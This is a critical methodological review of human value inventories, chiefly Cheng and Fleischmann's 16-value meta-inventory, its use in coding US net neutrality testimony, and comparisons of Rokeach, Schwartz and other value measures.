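Rokeach's survey counts as a source for spirituality because it includes "inner harmony", which Schwartz explains as being at peace with oneself. An atheist could value that as much as a believer. The survey also includes "salvation", a much more religious idea, but Cheng and Fleischmann put it under helpfulness. If they had put it under spirituality, the survey would still have counted as a source for both values, because it also includes "helpful". The count of five sources for spirituality is therefore right, though "salvation" would have been a better reason than "inner harmony" to include Rokeach. Jurkiewicz and Giacalone's list of workplace spirituality values is not among the five, despite its subject, because its ten values are things like integrity, trust and generativity.

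Cheng and Fleischmann kept spirituality because enough inventories contained a similar value. Schwartz had dropped it because respondents across cultures did not reliably treat it as a single value.

### Errors and close calls

Cheng and Fleischmann published the entries behind each of the 16 values, so readers can check those groupings, but they give only the names of the 32 rejected concepts. One published entry is wrong. Their table shows "autonomy" as a value from the List of Values, but it is not among the nine values they give for that inventory. Without it, freedom has eight sources instead of nine. They also missed "kindness" in Scott's inventory, which would have raised helpfulness from nine sources to ten. With both corrections, helpfulness is the most widely listed value instead of tying with freedom. They also say at one point that Jurkiewicz and Giacalone's inventory has seven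 values, after listing ten.

None of these slips changes which values qualify, but reversing some other decisions would. Cheng and Fleischmann count Bernthal's "survival" as security, though it refers to the survival of a business. Without it, security would have four sources, too few to qualify. Competence would also drop to four without Bernthal's entries on allocating resources and producing goods.

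Cheng and Fleischmann also divide fairness between two values. They count "fairness" from Ravlin and Meglino and from McDonald and Gandz as justice, but Bird and Waters's "fair treatment" and "fair competition" as equality. Moving Bird and Waters's entries to justice would give justice six sources and equality five. The distinction matters because, in Burchell and Saele's definitions, McDonald and Gandz's "fairness" includes recognising people on merit and "social equality" means avoiding differences in status, which a company that rewards merit may well create. The coders in Cheng's dissertation repeatedly confused equality with justice, which is unsurprising given that the list puts fairness under both.

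The choice of threshold matters even more than these decisions. Requiring six sources instead of five would have cut the list to 12 values, removing competence, justice, security and spirituality. Requiring four would have added obedience, and arguably health. A list with obedience but without justice would make little sense for most purposes, yet the threshold rule favors justice only because it appears in one more source.

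Cheng repeated the exercise for the 2012 dissertation with the same twelve inventories and the same rules, but ended up with 44 concepts instead of 48. The changes were as follows:

- Helpfulness rose to ten sources, because Cheng now counted Scott's "kindness".
- Wealth rose to seven, because "a comfortable life" from Rokeach's survey, previously a concept of its own, now counted as wealth.
- Broad-mindedness fell to five, because Cheng no longer counted "special consideration" from Bird and Waters.
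- "Change", also previously a separate concept, became part of creativity.
- Obedience and trust disappeared from both the accepted and the rejected concepts, without explanation.
- Accomplishment became achievement, creativity became innovation and self-respect became identity.

The mistaken "autonomy" stayed in the table. "Salvation" no longer counted as helpfulness, but Cheng didn't move it to spirituality either.

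It is somewhat reassuring that both versions have the same 16 groups, even if three have new names. But at least one new name could mislead, because someone can have a strong sense of identity and little self-respect, yet the entries under those two names are the same. Agreement between two versions by the same researcher is also a weak test of the grouping. A better test would be for two people to group the 265 entries separately and compare their results, but neither publication reports doing this.

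### What a count of sources measures

Counting sources works best if the inventories were developed independently, but several were not. Kahle and colleagues drew on Rokeach for the List of Values, and Cheng notes that Rokeach's survey also influenced Schwartz's. Of Rokeach's 36 values, 26 appear in Schwartz's survey under the same or nearly the same name.

Rokeach's influence can be tested by counting the Rokeach, Schwartz and Kahle inventories as a single source. Competence and spirituality then fall to four sources and security to three, all below the threshold of five. This test is strict, because five out of ten is a higher proportion than five out of twelve. With a threshold of four out of ten, only security would drop out. Most of the 16 values therefore don't depend on Rokeach's influence, but the ones near the threshold do.

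Six of the twelve inventories are about management or work, which favours the concerns of businesses. For example, health appears in four of the other six (Rokeach, Schwartz, the Life Values Inventory and, as "physical development", Scott) but in none of the work inventories, so it falls one short of the threshold. Competence appears in only two of the inventories that aren't about work, but it qualifies because three of the work inventories include something Cheng and Fleischmann could count as competence. If they had used fewer inventories for managers and more for, say, patients or parents, they might have kept health and dropped competence.

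Inventories also differ greatly in length, so they influence the result unequally. Ravlin and Meglino's four values can each support one of the 16, while England's 66 concepts support 13. A longer list is more likely to contain something that fits. It may also be less selective, since including a value in a list of 66 takes much less conviction than including it in a list of four.

The inventories don't all record the same kind of thing either. Scott asked 130 students what they admired in others, and Bird and Waters interviewed 193 managers about moral questions at work. Bernthal instead reasoned about what managers ought to consider, and Friedman and colleagues listed values that designers of technology should respect. The last two lists are evidence of what their authors thought important, which may differ from what the people affected think. Cheng and Fleischmann count both kinds of list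 equally. This is reasonable for collecting useful labels for coders, but it makes the counts a poor guide to what people generally value.

### What the 16 values leave out

Comparing the list with Schwartz's ten values shows where the gaps are. The comparison below follows the way Cheng and Fleischmann group the 56 items from Schwartz (1994):

| Schwartz's value | Corresponding values in the meta-inventory |
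|---|---|
| Self-direction | freedom, creativity |
| Stimulation | none |
| Hedonism | none |
| Achievement | accomplishment, competence, intelligence, self-respect |
| Power | wealth |
| Security | security, social order |
| Tradition | part of spirituality |
| Conformity | none |
| Benevolence | helpfulness, honesty, responsibility, part of spirituality |
| Universalism | broad-mindedness, equality, justice |

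The fit is only approximate. Self-respect, for example, includes "social recognition" and "preserving my public image", which Schwartz counts as power. Cheng and Fleischmann count the meta-inventory's only stimulation item, "a varied life", as creativity. The meta-inventory omits pleasure, daring, an exciting life, all four conformity items, and all six tradition items except "devout". It also omits concern for nature, although Schwartz, the Life Values Inventory and Value Sensitive Design all include it.

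These gaps matter when comparing groups. Suppose two communities agree about almost everything except how far children should defer to their parents. A survey based on the 16 values would have no question about this. A coder reading their speeches would have to ignore the subject or code it as social order or responsibility, and might then report that the communities differ in how much they value the law. In Schwartz's theory, tradition and conformity make up most of conservation, one of the four main directions in which people's values can differ. A researcher who uses the 16 values to compare religious and secular people, or older and younger generations, could easily miss the main difference between them.

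Conformity is more common in the inventories than the list of rejected concepts suggests. Cheng and Fleischmann rejected obedience, politeness and self-discipline only because they counted each separately. Schwartz puts all three under conformity. If Cheng and Fleischmann had done the same, the combined concept would have had six sources (England, Rokeach, Scott, Schwartz, McDonald and Gandz, and Friedman and colleagues), one more than justice.

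Pleasure is a similar case. Rokeach, Schwartz and the List of Values include pleasure or enjoyment, and England includes "leisure". The fifth source could be McDonald and Gandz's "humour", which Burchell and Saele define as creating fun and being light-hearted. Counting humour as pleasure is a stretch, but no more of one than counting thrift as wealth. The five-source rule is less objective than it looks, because earlier decisions about how broadly to group entries largely determined which values would pass it.

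Each of the 16 values matches at least one item in Schwartz's survey, so merging the survey with eleven other inventories added no new values to it. Privacy and trust might have been additions, but too few inventories included them. The merger mostly shortened Schwartz's list, since Cheng and Fleischmann used only 28 of his 56 items.

### Claims without survey data

Cheng and Fleischmann claim that their list of 16 values is more comprehensive than earlier inventories but still more manageable. To show that it is more comprehensive, they compare it with Ravlin and Meglino's four values and Jurkiewicz and Giacalone's supposed seven. To show that it is more manageable, they compare it with Schwartz's 56 items and England's 66 concepts. The list does have a wider range than the short inventories, and coders can keep it in mind more easily than the long ones. But Cheng and Fleischmann should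 compare their 16 categories with Schwartz's ten categories rather than his 56 items, and his ten cover more than their 16.

They also claim that the list minimises "the intercorrelation between categories" and so makes each one distinct. To measure this correlation, they would have needed people to rate the 16 values, so they could check whether those who rate one value highly also tend to rate another highly, but they collected no ratings. Schwartz's results give reason to expect considerable overlap, since "successful" and "capable" both belong to achievement in his survey, and "freedom" and "creativity" both belong to self-direction. Merging "achievement" with "success" may well spare coders some confusion, as Cheng and Fleischmann argue, but two categories can be easy to tell apart in a text even if the same people tend to care about both.

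This lack of evidence is common in the field. Hanel (2018), in *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, criticises developers of new value models for explaining the theoretical advantages of their approach without testing whether it predicts behaviour better than earlier models. Cheng and Fleischmann acknowledge that their list still needs validation, and they expect researchers to adapt it to their own subjects. This adaptability reasonably answers some of the objections about missing values. For example, a researcher studying congressional hearings on internet regulation can leave out pleasure because few witnesses mention it.

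However, adapting the list can prevent the direct comparisons that a common list was supposed to make possible. For example, readers can't directly compare two teams' results if one team adds obedience and the other merges equality with justice.

The planned validation is also narrower than the paper's claims. Cheng and Fleischmann proposed to have coders apply the 16 values to testimony, then combine the values that coders often confused and discard those that rarely came up across a wide range of policy issues. They would then repeat the process for other subjects. This could show which values coders can recognise reliably, but not whether the list covers what people care about. Combining and discarding values can only shorten the list, so the process would not restore obedience or respect for tradition, because coders cannot count a value they have no category for.

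## Coding values in United States hearings on net neutrality

In the 2012 dissertation, Cheng used the 16 values for their original purpose, which was to label what people say in public. The statements were about net neutrality, the principle that internet access providers should not control how customers lawfully use the network or discriminate between the websites and services they reach through it. Content companies such as Google and Amazon wanted the government to enforce this principle, while access providers such as AT&T, Comcast and Verizon opposed regulation.

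### Testimony instead of a survey

Cheng chose not to rely on a questionnaire because people may not know their own values or may not answer truthfully. The people who matter most in a policy debate, such as lawmakers and industry representatives, may also refuse to spend time on a survey or to risk answering it.

Testimony solves the problem of access because it is already public. Researchers can also study testimony from several years back and recode the same text if they find a mistake. Testimony helps less with the other two problems, because witnesses don't gain insight into their own values by testifying, and a lobbyist probably has more reason to distort the truth in front of a Senate committee than on an anonymous form.

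The material consists of written statements by 102 speakers at hearings held in 2006, 2008 and 2011 by the Senate, the House of Representatives and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications. The speakers were 38 government representatives, 34 interest group representatives, 12 academics, 8 access providers, 7 content providers and 3 other individuals.

Coders read each sentence in context and labelled it with all the values they thought it expressed, if any. Cheng chose to label sentences because a single word carries too little meaning, and a label for a whole paragraph doesn't show how much of it the speaker devoted to a value.

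### Cohen's kappa

Labels like these are useful only if two people working separately would mostly assign the same ones. The obvious check is the percentage of sentences on which they agree, but this is misleading for values that rarely come up. Two coders who hardly ever use a category will agree on nearly every sentence just by leaving it blank. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

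Here p_o is the proportion of sentences on which the coders agree, and p_e is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses the category.

Cheng's first test of the 16 values included an extreme case. One coder marked 11 of 356 sentences as broad-mindedness and the other marked none. They therefore agreed on the remaining 345 sentences, or 96.9%, which sounds excellent. To find the agreement expected by chance, multiply the two coders' rates of marking a sentence, multiply their rates of leaving it blank, and add the two results:

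p_e = (11/356 × 0/356) + (345/356 × 356/356) = 345/356

The agreement expected by chance (p_e) equals the actual agreement (p_o), so kappa is 0. The second coder would have agreed with the first just as often without reading the testimony. If neither coder ever uses a category, as happened with spirituality, p_o and p_e are both 1, and kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

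Cheng used a common set of labels for kappa, in which .41 to .60 is "moderate" and .61 to .80 is "substantial", and acknowledged that the cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary. The kappas in the dissertation probably overstate agreement slightly, because Cheng trained two undergraduates as coders and reported agreement with the one whose coding was more consistent with Cheng's own.

### Three attempts at a coding scheme

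Cheng began with Schwartz's 56 items. After an hour of training, two coders labelled four randomly chosen testimonies containing 226 sentences. Cheng reports that both coders used only 18 of the items more than once, but the published counts show that one coder used four of those 18 just once. The coders reached at least moderate agreement on seven items: creativity (.76), honest (.66), equality (.54), freedom (.47), wealth (.46), politeness (.43) and influential (.43). One coder marked freedom in 41 sentences and the other in 15.

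For the second attempt, Cheng dropped items that the coders seldom used, merged those they confused and reworded those they found hard to understand. The coders then applied the resulting ten categories to the same four testimonies. Seven again reached at least moderate agreement: wealth (.77), independence (.69), power (.66), human welfare (.65), importance (.61), innovation (.60) and law and order (.49). Agreement was only .32 for effectiveness and 0 for personal welfare, and neither coder used nature. Some improvement was likely in any case, because Cheng had revised the categories after seeing where the coders disagreed about these same sentences.

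Human welfare covered too many values in this scheme, including equality, social justice, responsibility and national security. Cheng thought some of the distinctions between these values might matter in the debate, and used the meta-inventory to recover them.

The third attempt therefore started from the 16 values, with more training and stricter instructions. It took four rounds, each using four randomly drawn testimonies. In the first round, eight values reached at least moderate agreement, but agreement on some of the others was very poor. One coder marked 63 sentences as competence and the other marked seven. For intelligence, they marked seven and six, and the negative kappa (−.02) implies that they had no sentence in common.

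Cheng then dropped helpfulness, security, competence, broad-mindedness, honesty, intelligence and spirituality, and merged identity and achievement into a single category, honor. Cheng kept equality despite its kappa of .14, considering it important to the debate. Agreement on equality rose in the second round but fell in the third, when agreement on responsibility also fell. Cheng dropped both values, along with effectiveness, a category from the second attempt that Cheng had restored for the third round. Six values remained for the fourth round and for a final check, in which a second coder labelled 20 testimonies containing 2,815 sentences, about 30% of the total.

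| Value | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Final check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | .62 | .73 | .71 | .67 | .72 |
| Social order | .61 | .72 | .74 | .69 | .68 |
| Wealth | .64 | .74 | .70 | .78 | .63 |
| Freedom | .72 | .71 | .73 | .73 | .62 |
| Honor | .68 (as identity) | .53 | .86 | .49 | .43 |
| Justice | .49 | .69 | .51 | .59 | .42 |
| Responsibility | .66 | .53 | .35 | dropped | |
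| Equality | .14 | .43 | .13 | dropped | |

The final check is the best measure of how well the coders agreed, because it covers far more text than any of the rounds. Agreement was good for innovation and social order, reasonable for wealth and freedom, and fairly weak for honor and justice. One coder found justice in 696 sentences and the other in 472.

Cheng concludes that the meta-inventory reduced ambiguity more than Schwartz's list did. The comparison is unfair to Schwartz, because the coders had less training and 40 more categories to choose from when they used his items. A fairer comparison is with the ten categories derived from his list. Seven of those ten reached moderate agreement on the first try, compared with eight of the meta-inventory's 16. Four of the final six values also have close counterparts among the ten: wealth, innovation, freedom (independence) and social order (law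 and order). Shortening the list and training the coders probably improved agreement more than consulting eleven other inventories did.

### What separated supporters from opponents

Cheng then coded all 9,513 sentences alone and found at least one of the six values in 83% of them. Based on their arguments, 55 speakers supported net neutrality rules, 40 opposed them, and seven did neither or both. The speakers' positions were much easier to code than their values. Two coders agreed on the speaker's position in 19 of 20 testimonies, for a kappa of .90.

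Opponents wrote longer testimonies on average (106 sentences against 89), so Cheng compared the proportion of each testimony devoted to each value. A first test across all three groups found differences in freedom, justice and wealth. To compare supporters with opponents, Cheng used the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks the 95 testimonies from the smallest proportion to the largest and checks whether one side's ranks are higher than chance would explain. Because the test uses only the ranks, a few testimonies devoted entirely to wealth would have little effect on the result.

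Cheng gives no effect sizes, but they can be calculated from U. There are 55 × 40 = 2,200 ways to pair a supporter with an opponent. For freedom, U is 584.5, which is .27 of 2,200. The opponent therefore devoted more of their testimony to freedom in 27% of pairs and the supporter in 73%, counting each tie as half a pair for each side. If the two sides did not differ, both figures would be 50%.

| Value | Average rank, supporters | Average rank, opponents | U | p | Side that used it more, and in how many pairs |
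|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 57.37 | 35.11 | 584.5 | <.001 | Supporters, 73% |
| Justice | 56.27 | 36.63 | 645 | .001 | Supporters, 71% |
| Wealth | 40.83 | 57.86 | 705.5 | .003 | Opponents, 68% |
| Innovation | 44.00 | 53.50 | 880 | .097 | Opponents, 60% |
| Honor | 44.11 | 53.35 | 886 | .105 | Opponents, 60% |
| Social order | 45.14 | 51.94 | 942.5 | .235 | Opponents, 57% |

The differences in freedom, justice and wealth are fairly large and would remain statistically significant after correcting for testing six values. They also fit the arguments in the hearings, where supporters talked about free speech and equal access, and opponents about property rights and the incentive to invest in networks.

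No value distinguished supporters of net neutrality from opponents in all three years. Justice did so only in 2006, freedom in 2008 and 2011, and wealth in 2006 and 2008. In 2011 supporters talked about wealth more than opponents did. Cheng calls this reversal statistically significant in the text and attributes it to supporters answering claims about jobs and investment, but the dissertation's table gives p = .085, from nine testimonies on each side, so the reversal may be due to chance.

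Some of the overall difference could also reflect the types of organization on each side. All seven content providers were supporters, and six of the eight access providers were opponents. Content providers appealed to freedom more than access providers did (p = .008), and access providers appealed more to wealth (p = .005). These companies supplied only 15 of the 102 testimonies, so they are unlikely to explain the whole difference. However, Cheng tested only one characteristic at a time. It would have been useful to compare the two sides within interest groups alone, which split 16 to 15.

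The justice result deserves the most caution. Cheng could usually have told which side a speaker was on while coding, and the category is so loose that even a slight tendency to code supporters' arguments as justice would widen the gap between the sides. Random disagreement between coders would blur a difference rather than create one.

### A different result from the same debate

The journal article *The Role of Innovation and Wealth in the Net Neutrality Debate* (Cheng, Fleischmann and colleagues, 2012) covers only 28 testimonies (2,294 sentences) from one Senate hearing in 2006 and one FCC hearing in 2008. It doesn't use the meta-inventory. Its ten categories came from a pilot study with Schwartz's items and are the same as those in the dissertation's second attempt.

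In the article, supporters of net neutrality appealed more to innovation and opponents appealed more to wealth, and both differences were significant (p < .05). The gap for innovation looks large, with 125 sentences from supporters and 36 from opponents. The two sides did not differ significantly in their appeals to freedom, which is labeled "independence" in the article.

The two studies therefore agree about wealth and disagree about innovation. In the dissertation, opponents appealed to innovation slightly more overall, and significantly more in 2008 (p = .032). The studies define innovation almost identically, so the disagreement more likely comes from the choice of testimonies. The article covered only 14 supporters and 12 opponents, so a few speakers could account for much of the difference. Supporters argued that an open network lets start-ups launch new services without asking permission,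 while opponents argued that regulation would discourage innovation in the network itself. The dissertation's larger sample deserves more weight, and it gives little reason to associate innovation mainly with supporters.

It is also unclear how much text the article's reliability figures cover. Cheng and colleagues describe a second coder labelling 1,279 sentences, but the kappas they give for the ten categories match those the dissertation reports for 226 sentences.

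### The case of equality

Dropping equality was justified. In the third round, one coder marked 20 sentences for equality and the other marked seven, and the kappa implies that only two sentences were marked by both. A comparison of two groups on such a category would depend heavily on who did the coding.

Equality is central to the debate over whether networks must treat all traffic alike. Cheng used the meta-inventory partly to separate equality from human welfare, but still ended up without equality as a separate value.

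The trouble may have come from the definitions more than from the value itself. In the first attempt, which used Schwartz's short definition ("equal opportunity for all"), equality had the third-highest kappa of the 18 items. Schwartz defined social justice separately, as correcting injustice and caring for the weak, whereas the meta-inventory included entries about fairness under both equality and justice. The first attempt used different testimonies and only a few sentences about equality, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that coders can recognise equality when its definition doesn't overlap with that of justice.

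Sentences about equality could still count as justice after equality was dropped as a category, because Cheng's final definition of justice starts with "being treated equally and fairly." The definition also includes fair distribution, people's capabilities and needs, and protection of the weak. No other category covered responsibility in this way.

The merger did remove the distinction between fairness and equality, which matters in this debate. Opponents complained that a few heavy users generate much of the traffic, and one opponent, Downes, told Congress that a level playing field "doesn't mean everyone gets a trophy". Someone who says that heavy users should pay more is appealing to fairness against equal treatment, while a supporter who wants all traffic treated alike is appealing to equality. Both can count as justice, so the higher score for supporters doesn't show which idea of justice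 they used more, or whether opponents simply had a different one.

Merging categories that coders confuse makes a measure more reliable but less informative. This can be sensible, but it is better to do it after the coding. Coders could have kept marking equality and justice separately, and Cheng could have reported a kappa for each before combining them for the comparison. Readers could then at least have seen what went into the combined score.

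Agreement between coders is evidence that they have learned to apply the same rules. Cheng and colleagues go too far when they call it "the objective evidence that the coding scheme reflects reality". In their article, a sentence about how changes in technology and law were reshaping consumers' experience online counted as wealth, on the grounds that talk of consumers implies a pursuit of material possessions. Two coders could follow that rule with a kappa of 1, and their counts would still be a poor measure of how much a speaker cares about money.

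### Held values or chosen rhetoric

Cheng warns that witnesses polish their testimony carefully, so it may reflect values they want to convey as well as values they hold. Several results suggest that the values witnesses want to convey strongly influence their testimony.

Much of the testimony coded as honor consists of speakers presenting their credentials. Vinton Cerf of Google, for example, introduced himself as one of the engineers who had worked on the internet's underlying software. Nearly everyone who testifies presents credentials in a similar way, whether or not they care much about esteem.

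The scores also mix support for a value with opposition to it. Fleischmann, Takayama and colleagues (2015), in *Thematic Analysis of Words that Invoke Values in the Net Neutrality Debate*, explain that the coding included positive, negative and neutral statements about each value. Republicans scored higher than Democrats on social order, but according to Cheng, they were mostly arguing for deregulation and against the FCC's authority, so their higher score reflects opposition to rules more than support for them.

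Speakers in 2011 devoted more of their testimony to social order than speakers in 2006 or 2008. Cheng attributes this to an April 2010 court ruling that the FCC had not shown it had the authority to impose net neutrality rules, and to the new rules the FCC issued that December. The speakers were responding to a changed legal question. Values in Schwartz's sense are supposed to hold across situations, so a score that changes with the legal situation is probably measuring something else.

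The comparison is still useful. It shows which values each side appeals to in public, which is hard to learn from a survey and indicates what the speakers expect to persuade lawmakers. But Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't always see the intentions behind an argument, and then conclude that their method is an example of how to identify "the values held by stakeholders". Nothing in either study supports this stronger claim. Testing it would require independent evidence of what the speakers value, such as their answers to a questionnaire, and the difficulty of getting those answers was one reason for using testimony.

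### Later uses

The same group later automated the coding. Fleischmann and colleagues used the dissertation's labels to train a program that builds a "values dictionary", a list of words and two-word phrases with the values each one signals. The program starts with the values that most often accompany each word, then makes small changes until it finds no further improvement. The researchers tested it by training it on 101 of the 102 testimonies and having it label the one left out, and they repeated this for every testimony.

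The researchers measured accuracy with F1, which combines precision (the share of the program's labels that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct labels that it finds) and is 1 for a perfect result. The dictionary scored .71, about the same as an earlier program whose workings were much harder to inspect. The researchers left out honor because their earlier programs had not matched human coders on it as well as on the other five values.

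An advantage of the dictionary is that people can read it. The words for freedom include "choice" and "unfettered", but also "censorship" and "gatekeeper", so a complaint about lost freedom raises the score just as praise of freedom does. The researchers found no theme for 38 of the 70 words, including "edit" and "greatly". Some of these are probably in the dictionary only by chance, because of the particular testimonies used. A dictionary trained on net neutrality may also not work well on another subject, and Fleischmann and colleagues say this still needs testing.

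The program also learns only from Cheng's labels, so it can copy Cheng's reading of justice but can't improve on it. When Fleischmann and colleagues review earlier work, they cite the 2012 article's finding that supporters of net neutrality value innovation more, but they don't mention that the dissertation, which supplied their training data, tended toward the opposite result.

Software engineering researchers also use the meta-inventory, mostly as a reference. *Operationalizing Human Values in Software Engineering* lists it among six well-known models of values and describes it as useful for spotting synonyms, such as Schwartz's "achievement" and Rokeach's "a sense of accomplishment". The same survey describes a study by Perera and colleagues, who used Schwartz's scheme instead to look for human values in 1,350 software-engineering papers. They judged 216 of the papers (16%) directly relevant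 to values.

Shams, Shahin and colleagues (2021) also used Schwartz's theory rather than the meta-inventory in *Human Values in Mobile App Development*, a study of farming apps in Bangladesh. They mention the meta-inventory in their history of the field, but chose Schwartz's theory because it is the most cited and widely used, and stayed open to values it lacks. From interviews with 13 people who make the apps and focus groups with 20 women who farm and use them, they identified 22 values that the apps should reflect. The existing apps neglected seven of these, including accessibility and pleasure. Pleasure is on Schwartz's list but not among the meta-inventory's 16 values.

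## Whether one inventory can stand in for another

Anyone who merges two inventories has to assume that items with similar names measure the same value. Cheng and Fleischmann assumed this when they counted "autonomy" and "independence" as freedom. Coders can't test the assumption, because their labels only show how readers sort words. Researchers have to test it by giving the inventories to respondents, preferably the same people for both. Psychologists use the term "jingle fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that two measures are equivalent because they share a name.

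### What would count as evidence

The most direct evidence that two inventories measure the same value is a high correlation between their scores for it. If "freedom" in one inventory and "independence" in another are the same value, people who score high on one should score high on the other. The two scores should also correlate more with each other than with scores for other values.

How high the correlation should be depends on how reliable the scores are, because random error in either score weakens it. If Cronbach's alpha is a fair measure of reliability, the highest correlation to expect is:

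r_max = √(α₁ × α₂)

Two scales with alphas of .50 should correlate at no more than about .50, even if they measure the same thing. Many value scales are about this unreliable, so a moderate correlation between two of them is weak evidence about whether they measure the same thing.

Researchers can also check whether two inventories have the same structure, meaning that each value has the same neighbours and opposites in both. This is easier, because different people can answer each inventory, but a match is weaker evidence that the inventories are interchangeable. Even if people who care about equality tend to care less about obedience in both samples, someone who scores high on equality in one inventory might not do so in the other. A clear difference in structure, however, would be good evidence that the inventories are not interchangeable.

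Finally, two scales for the same value should predict behaviour equally well, but equal prediction doesn't prove that they measure the same thing. For example, age and income can both predict whether someone votes, but neither is a measure of the other.

### Schwartz's values from Rokeach's items

Rokeach's and Schwartz's surveys should be among the easiest inventories to match, because Schwartz took many of his items from Rokeach. He and Wolfgang Bilsky had also sorted Rokeach's values into types before the Schwartz Value Survey existed. *Toward a Theory of the Universal Content and Structure of Values* describes seven types that they had first found in samples from Germany and Israel.

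Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*, tried to calculate Schwartz's ten values from Rokeach's 36. They used the LISS panel, a representative online panel of Dutch households whose members have answered Rokeach's items since 2008. Members see only a word or short phrase for each value, and rate each one from 1 to 7 instead of ranking the values.

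Three native Dutch-speaking value experts translated the items into English, and the researchers compared the items with Schwartz's definitions. They excluded six items as unsuitable, including "happiness", which they considered an emotion or a concept, and "the family", a Dutch translation of "family security" that left out "security". They provisionally assigned the other 30 to Schwartz's values.

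They then split the 6,768 respondents from 2008 into ten random groups and used multidimensional scaling to map the items for each group. The program started with every item at its predicted place on Schwartz's circle, then moved the items to fit the correlations. An item passed if it stayed in its predicted region in most of the ten maps and did not fit badly.

Many items fell where Schwartz places them. In all ten maps, "equality" fell under universalism, "honest" and "forgiving" under benevolence, and "polite" and "obedient" under conformity. But "freedom", which Schwartz counts as self-direction, fell under universalism in all ten. The Dutch respondents saw the word without the short explanation in Schwartz's survey, and may have been thinking of freedom for everyone. Also in every map, "wisdom" fell under self-direction and "beauty" under stimulation, both instead of universalism, and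 "true friendship" fell under universalism instead of benevolence.

Smallenbroek and colleagues reassigned these four items and dropped five others, including "independent" and "competent". They also kept four poorly fitting items to cover more of the circle. One of these, "national security", is the only item in their security score, although it did not fall in the security region in any of the ten maps.

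| Schwartz's value | Rokeach items in the recommended score | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | honest, forgiving, helpful, loving, open | .62 |
| Universalism | a world at peace, equality, freedom | .57 |
| Achievement | achievement, intellectual, social recognition | .48 |
| Conformity | obedient, polite, proper | .46 |
| Stimulation | an exciting life, beauty | .42 |
| Self-direction | creative, wisdom | .18 |
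| Hedonism | a comfortable life | one item |
| Security | national security | one item |
| Power | none | |
| Tradition | none | |

The six alphas average .46, compared with .57 for the 21-item PVQ, the least reliable of Schwartz's four questionnaires, so Smallenbroek and colleagues are generous in describing them as comparable to his. Self-direction has by far the lowest alpha, at .18. Even if it measured the same value as self-direction in the 21-item PVQ, where GESIS found an alpha of .50, random error would limit the correlation between the two to about .30.

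Assigning items also takes a lot of judgement. In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) calculated nine of Schwartz's values from the same panel's Rokeach items. All three also co-wrote the 2025 study, which used eight.

### How good the match is

Smallenbroek and colleagues tested the items they had chosen by mapping them again with answers from 2013. The eight values appeared in the predicted order, and the map fitted significantly better than maps of randomly rearranged data. This test was easy to pass, because the researchers had already chosen and reassigned items according to where they fell, and the program started from the predicted circle and pushed the items onto it. "National security" alone accounted for 17% of the remaining misfit.

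The map was also very similar to one based on Dutch respondents' answers to the 21-item PVQ in the European Social Survey in 2012. The congruence coefficient, a measure of how well two maps match, was .97, and researchers usually treat two maps as equal if it is above .95. But a program that pushes values onto a circle makes any two maps look more alike, so this figure probably overstates the match.

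The average importance of the values is more convincing evidence because it doesn't depend on the circle. Of the eight values the two questionnaires share, benevolence ranked first and stimulation last in both. Only self-direction differed by more than one place, ranking second in the PVQ and fifth in the Rokeach version. The PVQ has an item about being free and making one's own decisions, which Dutch respondents rated very highly, whereas the Rokeach score for self-direction includes neither freedom nor independence.

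The two questionnaires also produced some of the same group differences. Women and older people scored higher on universalism in both, by similar amounts. But older people scored higher on conformity in the 21-item PVQ (a standardised coefficient of .17), while the Rokeach items showed no significant relationship between age and conformity (−.02). An 11-item PVQ from the World Values Survey showed none either (−.04), so two short versions of Schwartz's own questionnaire can also lead to different conclusions.

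Smallenbroek and colleagues also report that all three questionnaires relate security to gender in a similar way, although their figures don't support this. Men scored lower than women on the Rokeach item and the 21-item PVQ (−.21 and −.22) but slightly higher on the 11-item version (.11), unless that last figure is a misprint.

The evidence still lacks a correlation between the Rokeach-based scores and Schwartz's for the same people. Smallenbroek and colleagues recommend this test for future research, but some members of their panel had answered both Rokeach's items and the 11-item PVQ, so they could have run at least a rough version of it. For now, the Rokeach-based scores for universalism and benevolence look like reasonable substitutes for Schwartz's when comparing large groups, but I would not use those for self-direction or security this way.

 

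### Which questionnaire predicts behaviour best

Hanel and his co-authors, Litzellachner and Maio, gave seven value measures to 271 psychology students at Cardiff University. The seven were the 57-item PVQ-RR, Rokeach's survey, the updated version of Allport's six types, Inglehart's and Hofstede's measures, and two others:

- The Basic Value Survey, by the psychologist Valdiney Gouveia, has 18 items in six categories.
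- The Social Value Orientation scale has no value words. Respondents choose nine times how to divide points between themselves and a stranger, and those who mostly choose equal shares count as "prosocial".

The researchers wanted to test whether newer models of values predict behaviour better than older ones, but they had to drop four of the seven measures. Hofstede's, Inglehart's and Allport's were too unreliable in this sample. Rokeach's scores overlapped too much for a regression to separate their effects (multicollinearity). Ranking always creates some overlap, because 17 of a person's 18 ranks determine the last. The study therefore can't show whether Schwartz's questionnaire predicts behaviour better than Rokeach's.

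For each of the remaining three outcomes, the researchers calculated how much of the variation the values explained, adjusting for the number of values in each measure. The students reported these outcomes themselves, and 212 of the 236 students in this analysis were women.

| Outcome | PVQ-RR | Basic Value Survey | Social Value Orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping others | 14% | 6% | under 1% |
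| Mental health | 16% | 3% (not significant) | under 1% |
| Environmental behaviour | 23% | 8% | 2% |

Schwartz's questionnaire clearly did best, and adding Gouveia's values to it did not significantly improve any of the three predictions. A second analysis included only values that correlated with the outcome on their own. In that analysis, one of Gouveia's categories slightly improved the prediction of helping.

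The result for environmental behaviour depends largely on one value, Schwartz's "universalism–nature". Its correlation with the behaviour was .48, which corresponds to 23% of the variation, as much as the adjusted figure for all 19 values together. One of the items measuring it describes a person who thinks it is important to care for nature, and Gouveia's survey has no such item. Hanel and his co-authors acknowledge that overlap in wording between the PVQ-RR and the behaviour questions may explain some of the PVQ-RR's success.

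A more reliable inventory isn't always a better predictor. In a 2013 study, Datler, Jagodzinski and Schmidt found that Inglehart's measure was less reliable than Schwartz's but predicted outcomes such as openness to immigration and church attendance more consistently.

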